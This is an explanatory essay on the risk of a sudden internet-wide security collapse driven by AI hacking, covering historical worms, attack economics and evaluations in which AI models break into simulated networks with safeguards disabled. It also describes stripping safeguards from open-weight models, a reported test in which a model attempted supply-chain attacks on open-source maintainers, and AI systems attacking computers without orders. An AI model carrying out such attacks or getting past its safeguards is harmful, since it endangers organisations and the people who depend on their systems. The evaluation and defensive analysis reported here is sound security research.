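# Sudden Internet-Wide Security Collapse as an AI Risk

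## What an internet-wide security collapse would be

An internet-wide security collapse is an event in which linked causes make a large share of connected organisations lose control of their systems or data faster than they can repair them. Nothing on that scale has happened yet. People have warned of it since the early 1990s, long before anyone thought of it as an AI risk. The warnings have become more urgent because AI models can now find and use security holes that once took rare expertise. A collapse could start with criminals or a state using such models as tools, or with an AI system that malfunctions or attacks other computers without orders.

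### The basic terms

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Anthropic's security announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful engineering. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview built one by combining several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine.

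A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers learn of before a fix is available. (Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw the software's developers did not know about.) In October 2026, attackers were using a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, about four days before PHP's developers announced it. A *patch* is a software update that removes a vulnerability. Microsoft released patches for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record month according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A patch works only once someone installs it, and much of the argument about collapse depends on that delay.

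The remaining terms describe what attackers do once they have a way in. A *worm* is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers whose owners had not installed a month-old patch. A *botnet* is a large set of hijacked machines under one control. In 2016, attackers used Mirai, a botnet of home cameras and routers, against the company that helped browsers find Twitter and Netflix. *Ransomware* locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2021, it led Colonial Pipeline to stop pumping fuel to the US East Coast for several days. A *data breach* is the theft or exposure of data held by an organisation. In autumn 2026, attacks on at least nine large South Korean banks exposed the financial data of tens of thousands of people, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot excerpted in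 *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026).

### Three tests and three forms

None of those incidents was a collapse, which must be sudden, linked and society-wide. Sudden means that the damage arrives over days or weeks. Linked means that the victims share a cause (the same flaw, supplier or attacker) and were not hit in the same month by coincidence. Society-wide means that so many organisations are hit at once that those still working cannot cover for the rest.

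The South Korean breaches were probably linked, since investigators suspect one 26-year-old man, but they hit one industry in one country. The closest case on the third test was a faulty update that the security firm CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. It grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, as ABC News recalled in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The disruptions were sudden and linked, but CrowdStrike withdrew the update the same day, and no attacker was working against the people making the repairs.

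A collapse could take three forms, which need not come together:

- Mass exposure of private data. Services keep running, but the messages, medical files and bank records of a large part of the population end up in the hands of strangers.
- Mass disruption of services. Payments, hospitals, phones or power stop because the computers behind them have stopped. The attackers may not have copied a single file.
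- Withdrawal. People and firms disconnect because they no longer trust the network.

Withdrawal stretches the definition a little, since a firm that unplugs its own server still controls it. It belongs here because it has the same cause as the other forms and also leaves users without the service. It also has the clearest small-scale precedent. While website owners waited for the PHP patch in October 2026, the forum 4chan switched to read-only, Something Awful shut its forums, and the bookmarking service Pinboard was offline, along with several others listed in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *The internet's Wuhan moment* (2026), the technology writer Azeem Azhar expects some of this withdrawal to last, leaving the internet safer but less open.

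All three forms differ from the steady rise in breaches that the world has had so far. BBC Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* cites a World Economic Forum figure that weekly attacks grew by 58% in the two years before 2025, and adds that AI-enabled attacks grew by 89% in 2025 alone. Most of that growth came from better phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over money or passwords. A trend like this can continue for years and do a great deal of harm without passing the three tests. Each victim can still get help from a bank, an insurer and a repair team, because they are not all busy with other emergencies. If a year's breaches happened in one week, that help would run out. Even steep growth in attacks is therefore weak evidence about collapse.

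### Thirty years of warnings

In 1991, the security writer Winn Schwartau told Congress that American computers were so badly protected that they amounted to "an Electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Later that decade, Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick predicted an electronic attack that would cause more chaos than a well-placed nuclear strike.

Seven members of L0pht, a hacker group from Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the most famous claim of the period when they testified to a US Senate committee under their hacker names on 19 May 1998. Senator Fred Thompson asked whether the seven of them could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. In the Senate transcript, *S. Hrg. 105-609*, a witness called Mudge answers that they could, and that one of them could do it alone with a few packets of data. His method was to stop the big long-distance carriers, such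 as AT&T and MCI, from reaching each other for as long as the attackers liked. He thought the victims would need a few days just to work out what was happening. In *AI, hacking and the end of the world* (2026), Renaud Feil, who runs the French security-testing firm Synacktiv, traces the claim to weaknesses in BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach.

L0pht never carried out the attack, so its 30-minute claim remained untested, though the mechanism was plausible. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls the claim "partly real and partly bravado" in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. The hackers' economic argument has held up better than their time estimate. Mudge told the senators that companies sold insecure software because it was cheaper and easier to make, and because nobody held them liable when it failed.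 The 2026 arguments start from the same complaint.

The Pearl Harbor comparison was still in use in 2012, when Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of an attack that would "paralyze and shock the nation". Jason Healey, reviewing that history in the Atlantic Council's *Hazard, Outrage and Panetta's Cyber Speech*, thought Panetta was probably right to raise the alarm but complained that officials kept giving warnings without specifics. Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, who studied how Americans used the metaphor from 1991 to 2016, were more critical. They reported in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) that the warnings were often vague about who would mount such an attack. The Russian operations around the 2016 election looked nothing like the predicted strike on infrastructure, and in their view the fixation on doom had made the real threat harder to see.

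This record of failed predictions ought to lower anyone's estimate of a sudden collapse. I would not lower it to nothing, though, because

 the record comes from a period when an attack on this scale needed rare skill, and few of the people who had the skill wanted to use it that way. Schneier's essay is about the loss of that protection. "Script kiddies", people who run attack tools they could not have written, already had ability without skill. AI models extend this to almost anyone, including people who never went through the long training in which professionals also pick up their scruples.

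### The Vulnpocalypse

People worried about an internet-wide security collapse before any specific model prompted the concern. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) raised the prospect of "a singularity event for cyber attackers". On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public because the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, it gave access to large technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before rival models became as capable.

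The next day two security veterans published responses that used the word "Vulnpocalypse." Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, explained in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (2026) that colleagues had been using it for about six months to mean the point at which AI models find zero-days and write exploits for them faster than anyone can patch. Rob Joyce, formerly of the US National Security Agency, wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that he had been warning company boards for more than a year, and that they had been polite but unmoved. In Veracode's *Vulnpocalypse AI Driven Security Reckoning*, Chris Wysopal, one of the L0pht witnesses, who had testified in 1998 as Weld Pond, described the change as a compression of time, with years of hidden defects surfacing in months.

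Others thought the alarm was exaggerated. Under its headline about total collapse, BBC Science Focus quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who judged Mythos Preview only incrementally better than earlier models and felt "played". Feil suspects that AI companies and journalists are too close, since both gain attention from apocalypse stories. The commercial motive is real, but the maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux took the flaws seriously enough to patch them. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, made a better objection in the same magazine. He said that crashing the internet is "not very useful" to criminals, who would rather steal from particular targets, though he made an exception for hostile states.

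The forecasts grew more specific over the year. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.

### Hanson's argument and his readers' replies

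Much of the spring coverage moved straight from a pile of flaws to a catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson filled in the steps in May 2026 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *The Coming Hackastrophe*:

1. Programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but it takes longer and has to shape the design from the start. Most firms were in a hurry, so most software is full of holes.
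2. What has protected this software is the human labour it takes to find and exploit the holes.
3. AI systems now do that work far better, and within a year or two many firms will have such systems, which will then spread widely.
4. The same systems can help with patching, but security experts tell Hanson that in badly designed software a hole is much easier to use than to fix.
5. Firms will want to rewrite their code on secure principles. That takes time, and AI can help less than one might hope, because there is little secure software for it to learn from.
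6. For perhaps a few years, then, anyone will be able to hack most software cheaply. Customers will grow wary, and firms and app stores will offer fewer programs with fewer features.

The outcome Hanson predicts is a slow version of the withdrawal form of collapse. He expects a few years of scarcity, which would not count as sudden unless some event triggered the withdrawal all at once. He also says that nobody knows how exposed electricity, traffic lights or payment systems are, which leaves open how much harm the scarcity would do. One commenter's firm was already setting machines aside offline in case every connected PC went down for months.

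The best replies from readers of Overcoming Bias dispute steps 4 and 5. One reader pointed out that defenders can also use AI to watch traffic for odd patterns and block an intruder before serious damage, and that good security has layers, so not every hole needs fixing. Another answered that there are too many holes for this to help much, since an attacker who faces 80 weak parts instead of 100 still gets in. Mogull offers some evidence that layers help. He notes that Mythos Preview found many flaws in the core of Linux, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. It succeeded only where it already had some access to the machine. That is one model's result on one well-defended target, and models have improved since.

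A different objection is that Hanson's forecast is too optimistic. Even carefully built software has holes, as the OpenBSD case showed, so rewriting software on secure principles might not solve the problem. The reader who raised this guessed that if software did become unreliable within a year, it would stay so for at least five more. Another reader was more optimistic about the long run, because easy attacks might finally force firms to fix defects they had put off for years. That may well be right, but it would not help people who depend on the software in the meantime.

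### What has to go wrong

Hanson's slow squeeze would become a sudden collapse only if five things happened together. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32. These numbers are only an illustration, and the steps are not independent, since whatever makes exploits cheap also makes them easier to use widely.

1. Exploits become cheap. Attackers, or AI systems acting on their own, can get working exploits for important software without rare skill or a large budget.
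2. They have wide reach. The same flaw, supplier or update channel connects a large share of organisations, so that one success turns into millions.
3. Something starts it. A state, a criminal group or a lone vandal decides to attack at scale, or an AI system malfunctions. Bentley's point about motive applies here.
4. The consequences are serious. Losing control of the computers has to lead to stolen records that people can misuse, or to services that stop, and backups and manual procedures have to fall short.
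5. Repair comes too late. Blaster spread even though the patch had been out for a month, and Mogull expects tens of thousands of organisations to stay exposed even if developers fix every flaw, because they patch too slowly, cannot patch at all, or do not know what software they are running.

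## How AI lowers the cost of finding and exploiting flaws

Exploits become cheap if AI models can do the work that attackers used to need skilled people for. By late 2026, the best models could do most of that work in tests. They found unknown flaws in real software, wrote exploits for some of them, and took over simulated company networks without human help for a few hundred dollars of model usage. Attacks that investigators see on real networks are still much cruder.

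### The stages of an intrusion

A typical intrusion has four stages. The attacker finds a flaw, turns it into a working exploit, moves from the first machine to others on the same network, and then carries out the goal of the attack, such as copying or locking files. Many attackers skip the first two stages by using a stolen password or an old flaw that the victim never patched.

Models are strongest at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's discoveries in OpenBSD and Linux looked exceptional in April, but in October the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave that figure in a speech and attributed the pace to AI.

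For *The falling cost of a hack*, the security firm Xint had seven publicly available models look for a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. An older model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A newer one found it for $43 in July, and by September finding it took 13 minutes and cost about $4. Xint sells automated security testing, and it knew in advance that the flaw was there. Attackers don't know that before they search, so they will also pay for many searches that find nothing, and a new flaw will cost them more than $4 on average. These caveats cast less doubt on the fall in price than on the $4 figure itself.

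Building an exploit is harder than finding a flaw, because the exploit has to make the software fail in a way that is useful to the attacker and get past protections meant to prevent that. In expert-led tests on real targets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). It also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*), so that test can't show whether a later model is better at it.

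Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, tested the model on a harder set of tasks involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. The grades are only a rough guide to difficulty, since Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Neither model solved any task in the top grade, which Irregular calls Elite. This grade differs from the "elite exploits" in a survey by the research centre GovAI, which is covered with the estimates of likelihood.

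Moving through a network takes many steps, and until 2026 models usually failed at one of them. If an attack needs 32 steps in a row and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, with no retries, it will complete the whole attack about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 72% of the time. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore greatly raise the success rate of the whole attack. Success rates also rose in Irregular's tests of complete attacks, which include planning and recovering from mistakes, averaging 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

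Laboratory tests provide the least evidence about the last stage of an attack, because they usually end when the model gains control of a particular machine or account. A thief would still have to get the data out unnoticed and turn it into money. Criminals' own campaigns with AI agents provide better evidence about those steps, and they belong in a discussion of data theft.

### The UK's simulated networks

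The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are short puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

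Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and performance was still improving at that limit.

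Later models soon did as well or better. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. AISI thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a company could build a model that is good at hacking without intending to.

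These were easy targets, though. The Last Ones had a planted attack route, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI meant its next ranges to be harder. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC reviewed its design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software that looked for malicious activity on individual computers. AISI did not plant a way in. It told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems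 in the research section and let them choose the method.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished (a fault in the test equipment cut short the twelfth). GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, though some coverage compared that time with the five months it took to build the range.

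How the models got in may matter more than the price. They formed hypotheses about how the network's services behaved, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. Fixing published weaknesses can stop a model that only knows published techniques, but it doesn't help much against a model that can discover new weaknesses.

Three main conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. No security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. An error in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login, they effectively started as intruders with a foothold. Zorz also lists some smaller concessions: one of Windows' own protections was off because it did not work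 in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches.

Because of the head start, the test is weak evidence about breaking in from outside, but better evidence about what happens once an intruder is inside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger precautions. "Critical" is the top level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach it for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

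- It finds zero-days of every level of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and builds working exploits for them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it devises a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carries it out from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. Astra became the first model to get the rating, and OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November.

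Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion, and AISI thinks its results support the rating. That seems right if a hardened network still counts as a hardened target when nobody is defending it. The public evidence for the first criterion is weaker, but a model needs to meet only one of the two. That evidence covers one browser and one kernel, which are not "many" critical systems, and Irregular's Elite tasks remain unsolved.

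The rating describes what a model can do with its safeguards off and doesn't estimate how often people will manage to use it that way. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk security help and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor.

### From a simulated network to a real one

A well-run company has people watching its network, and a 15-hour run gives them time to notice an intruder and cut off the machines involved. Zero Energy offers no evidence on whether either Astra model could stay hidden, keep its access or do lasting damage under those conditions.

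In other respects, a real network may be easier to attack. Zero Energy was small and tidy, and experts had designed it with attackers in mind. Most organisations have forgotten old machines, hastily set up cloud services, and staff who will fall for a convincing phishing message. Real attackers could also give the model internet access, a bigger budget or a skilled person to steer it. For reasons like these, AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability, but their success rate against a guarded network could still be far below 12 out of 12.

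Reports from real networks are only a few months old. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Over the summer, several companies' models had reached real systems during security tests, and most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

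So attackers were not yet doing on real networks what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. Perhaps most attackers had no access to such a model without its safeguards, and little need for one while old flaws still worked. Real defences might also stop such attacks, but that explanation is less likely. Investigators may also miss an intrusion that uses an unknown flaw. The NCSC took the test seriously. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

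### Ability without skill

How long attackers will lack such models depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. After a developer releases one, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Schneier on Security predicts that these models will pass from person to person, as the script kiddies' tools did. Schneier thinks that having AI companies report malicious requests to the authorities would gain "a few months at best". He also doesn't think developers can remove the dangerous knowledge, because a model needs the same knowledge to find and repair flaws.

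He exaggerates when he calls the open models "just as good" as the leading companies' best. AISI measured the gap on hacking tasks at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026. At that point AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in November, has since done so. It performs about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. If the gap stays about the same, people will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra by roughly the spring of 2027.

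One of Schneier's readers objected that the number of unskilled attackers hardly matters, since a defence that stops one of them will stop them all. This objection works well for attackers who all run the same fixed program, but less well for AI models, which vary their approach from one attempt to the next. The first Mythos Preview failed on The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, but an attacker who made all ten would have got in. Another reader, building on Schneier's point about scruples, added that years of professional training also weed out impulsive people, who may be the most likely to do damage for its own sake.

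### When an attack pays

For attackers who want money, ability matters less than whether the attack is worth the expense. An attack pays on average when

*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the attacker gains from a success, and *C* is the cost of an attempt.

Suppose an online account is worth $50 to a thief and an attack on it has a 10% chance of succeeding, so the thief can expect $5 per attempt. If an attempt costs $500, the thief loses $495 on average, and the account is safe even if its owner has done nothing to protect it. If an attempt costs $1, the thief makes $4 on average and has a reason to attack every similar account. The account's defenses are the same in both cases, but at $1 per attempt it is no longer protected by the cost of attacking it.

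The same formula shows that an attack makes sense only if the target is worth more than *C* divided by *p*. With a 10% chance of success, a $500 attack makes sense only against targets worth more than $5,000, while a $1 attack makes sense against anything worth more than $10. Most of the newly exposed targets would be ordinary people and small organisations, whom skilled hackers previously had little reason to attack.

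David Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, calls such targets "secure by apathy". His examples include unpatched email servers, toy drones and internet-connected alarm clocks, which are insecure because hardly anyone has tried to attack them. He argues that language models will remove the protection this lack of interest provides by automating the work of attacking them, and that a success rate of even a couple of per cent could overwhelm incident responders. When he wrote, he was unsure that models were good enough. The 2026 tests remove much of that doubt, and the NCSC has reached a similar diagnosis. Horne blames the coming rise in incidents on flaws that organisations have "tolerated for far too long", and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes the exposure to "tech on the cheap". In November, Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply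 than humans could* (2026) reported new findings in connected devices, the kind of neglected target that Manheim had in mind.

Cheaper break-ins don't make every target profitable, because breaking in is only part of a criminal's costs. If turning the $50 account into cash takes $45 worth of someone's time, the thief clears $5 per success, or 50 cents per attempt, and a $1 attack no longer pays. The risk of prison also makes attacks less worthwhile. Some devices are worth nothing to a thief, however cheaply a model can break into them. Manheim answers that a hacked fridge can give an intruder a way into the other computers in the house. It could also join a botnet, as the cameras and routers in Mirai did. A vandal or a hostile state may value the disruption itself and be willing to lose money on it.

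The same calculation applies to better-defended targets. Suppose active defenders cut GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate from 12 out of 12 to 1 in 100. At $168 per attempt, a success would cost about $16,800, which could still be a bargain for someone stealing valuable research. In practice the attacker would probably do worse, because each failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

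Repeating an attack on other victims can be much cheaper than developing it. If an exploit for a widely used program costs $100,000 to develop, an attacker with one target would have to recover the whole sum from that victim. The development cost falls to 10 cents per machine if the attacker uses the exploit on a million machines with the same flaw.

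## How one failure can reach millions of systems at once

One exploit can work on a million machines only if they all have the same flaw, and many do because they run the same software. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or code. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their computers in any week. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals go down in a typical week, and a week with more than 20 is rare. Now suppose all 1,000 depend on one program, which fails in 1% of weeks and takes every hospital down with it. The long-run average is still ten hospitals a week, but in 99 weeks out of 100 no hospital goes down, and in the other week they all do, so none can take another's patients. A few quiet years are therefore weak evidence that depending on one program is safe.

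A single failure can reach millions of systems in three main ways. A worm can carry an exploit from machine to machine, a supplier can send a fault or malicious code to all its customers, or someone can break the mathematics that most of the internet uses to protect data.

### How fast a worm spreads

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled a worm that picks its targets at random:

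d*i*/d*t* = *K* × *i* × (1 − *i*)

- *i* is the share of the vulnerable machines that the worm has infected so far, from 0 to 1.
- *t* is the time in hours, so d*i*/d*t* is how fast that share is growing.
- *K* is the number of other machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean.
- 1 − *i* is the share that is still clean. It shrinks as the worm spreads, because more and more attempts land on machines that already have it.

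Growth is exponential at first and levels off as the worm runs out of targets. If *i*₀ is the share infected at the start, the worm has half the machines after

*t* = ln((1 − *i*₀) / *i*₀) / *K*

hours, where ln is the natural logarithm.

If ten of a million vulnerable machines are infected at the start, *i*₀ is 0.00001. Staniford and colleagues estimated *K* at 1.8 per hour for the Code Red worm of July 2001. At that rate, the worm infects half the machines in 6.4 hours, which is the natural logarithm of 99,999 (about 11.5) divided by 1.8. The first 10,000 infections take 3.8 of those hours, during which few people will have noticed anything. The worm then goes from half the machines to 99% in only another 2.6 hours.

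Now suppose the owners of half the machines had already installed a patch. With ten infected machines out of 500,000, *i*₀ is 0.00002. *K* falls to 0.9, because a random attempt is half as likely to land on a vulnerable machine. The logarithm is now about 10.8, and dividing it by 0.9 gives 12 hours. Patching half the machines nearly doubles the time everyone else has to react. The worm still reaches all the unpatched machines eventually, because the model doesn't include repairs.

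To make the first worm shrink from the start by cleaning infected machines, defenders would have to clean each one within 33 minutes of infection on average (an hour divided by 1.8). If half the machines were patched beforehand, they would have 67 minutes. People working by hand could not clean machines fast enough in either case.

The model also shows why widely used software is such an attractive target. If ten million machines had the flaw instead of one million, random attempts would succeed ten times as often and *K* would rise to 18. Starting from the same ten machines, the worm would infect half of the ten million in about 46 minutes.

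Staniford and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that every infected machine can reach every other machine, that all of them spread the worm at the same rate, and that nobody patches or unplugs anything during the outbreak. Their model still fit Code Red well, and the worm's return also provided a test of the effect of patching. Code Red died down after its first day, survived on machines whose clocks were wrong, and started spreading again on 1 August. This time *K* was about 0.7, which fits with owners having fixed slightly more than half the machines in the 11 days between. The exact rate is less certain. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red a doubling time of about 37 minutes, which would make the original *K* about 1.1.

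### Four worms and what stopped them

Moore and Shannon counted Code Red's victims in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (2001), and Moore and colleagues measured Slammer. The 2017 infection counts come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for GovAI.

| Worm | Machines infected | Speed | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | more than 359,000 | under 14 hours | a cutoff time in its code |
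| Slammer, January 2003 | at least 75,000 | over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | it ran out of vulnerable machines |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | about 230,000 | about seven hours | a researcher triggered an off switch in its code |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | about 670,000 | most within a day | its authors aimed it at Ukraine |

Code Red used a flaw in Microsoft's web server that had been public for a month. It was supposed to flood the White House website with traffic, but it targeted a fixed numerical address, so defenders could easily avoid the flood. Moore and Shannon thought the internet had "dodged a bullet", since the same worm could have wiped the machines it infected. Code Red also complicated the clean-up by infecting Microsoft's own update site, and it reinfected many machines while their owners were trying to patch them.

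The Slammer worm fit in a single packet of data. An infected machine could send out copies without waiting for replies, so only the speed of its connection limited how fast it spread the worm, and at first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer did nothing except spread, but the traffic alone overloaded networks, put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the outbreak.

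Many networks were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. According to Moore and colleagues, this relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Blocking also caused unusually little disruption, since Slammer used a channel that few important services needed. Had it used the same channel as ordinary web pages, networks would have had to choose between letting it through and cutting off the web. Jason Healey (2026) describes a single-firm case of the withdrawal form of collapse in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*. The investment bank where he worked at the time disconnected from the internet for a week while its staff installed patches.

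WannaCry and NotPetya both depended on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti call such tools *elite exploits*, meaning that they need no action by the user, give high-level control, and work on software that runs on more than ten million systems. Microsoft had released the patches in March 2017, about two months before WannaCry and more than three before NotPetya, so many possible victims were already safe.

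WannaCry was ransomware, apparently meant to raise money for North Korea. Each copy tried to contact a gibberish web address and encrypted files only if it got no answer. A researcher who noticed this registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. The security firm Kryptos Logic claims that this prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. That figure counts some machines more than once, so the number of computers protected must be lower.

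NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine disguised as ransomware. It spread inside networks but had no good way to jump between them, and about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. The total number of infections is uncertain because it is scaled up from one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine. The worm still crippled the shipping company Maersk, which it entered through a local accounting program installed on a single computer in the company's Ukrainian office.

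Three of the four worms stopped where they did because of mistakes or deliberate limits in their code. An AI model that checked the code could catch the mistakes, and an attacker who wanted maximum damage would leave out the limits. Halstead and Righetti estimate the cost of worst-case versions of the 2017 worms at around $100 billion. But other worms have reached far more machines than these four without causing a collapse. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers in 2000 by getting people to open an email attachment. Conficker hijacked around ten million in 2008, but fear of prosecution kept its owners from ever using them for a significant attack.

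### Shared suppliers and updates

NotPetya reached its first victims through the accounting program's update system. An attacker who controls a supplier does not need to search for victims, because the customers' machines download the malicious code and run it as a trusted update. The attack's reach depends on the number of customers and its speed on the update schedule, so the worm equation doesn't apply.

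The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 is the largest example, and it was an accident. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows to catch malware that hides from ordinary programs. A faulty configuration file made the software read memory it should not have read. Windows crashed, and on many machines it crashed again at every restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, more than 20 times as many as Code Red infected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that could not start were unable to download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

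The CrowdStrike failure hit 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the world's total. The damage was so visible because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations. The severity of a collapse therefore depends more on whose computers fail than on what share of them fail.

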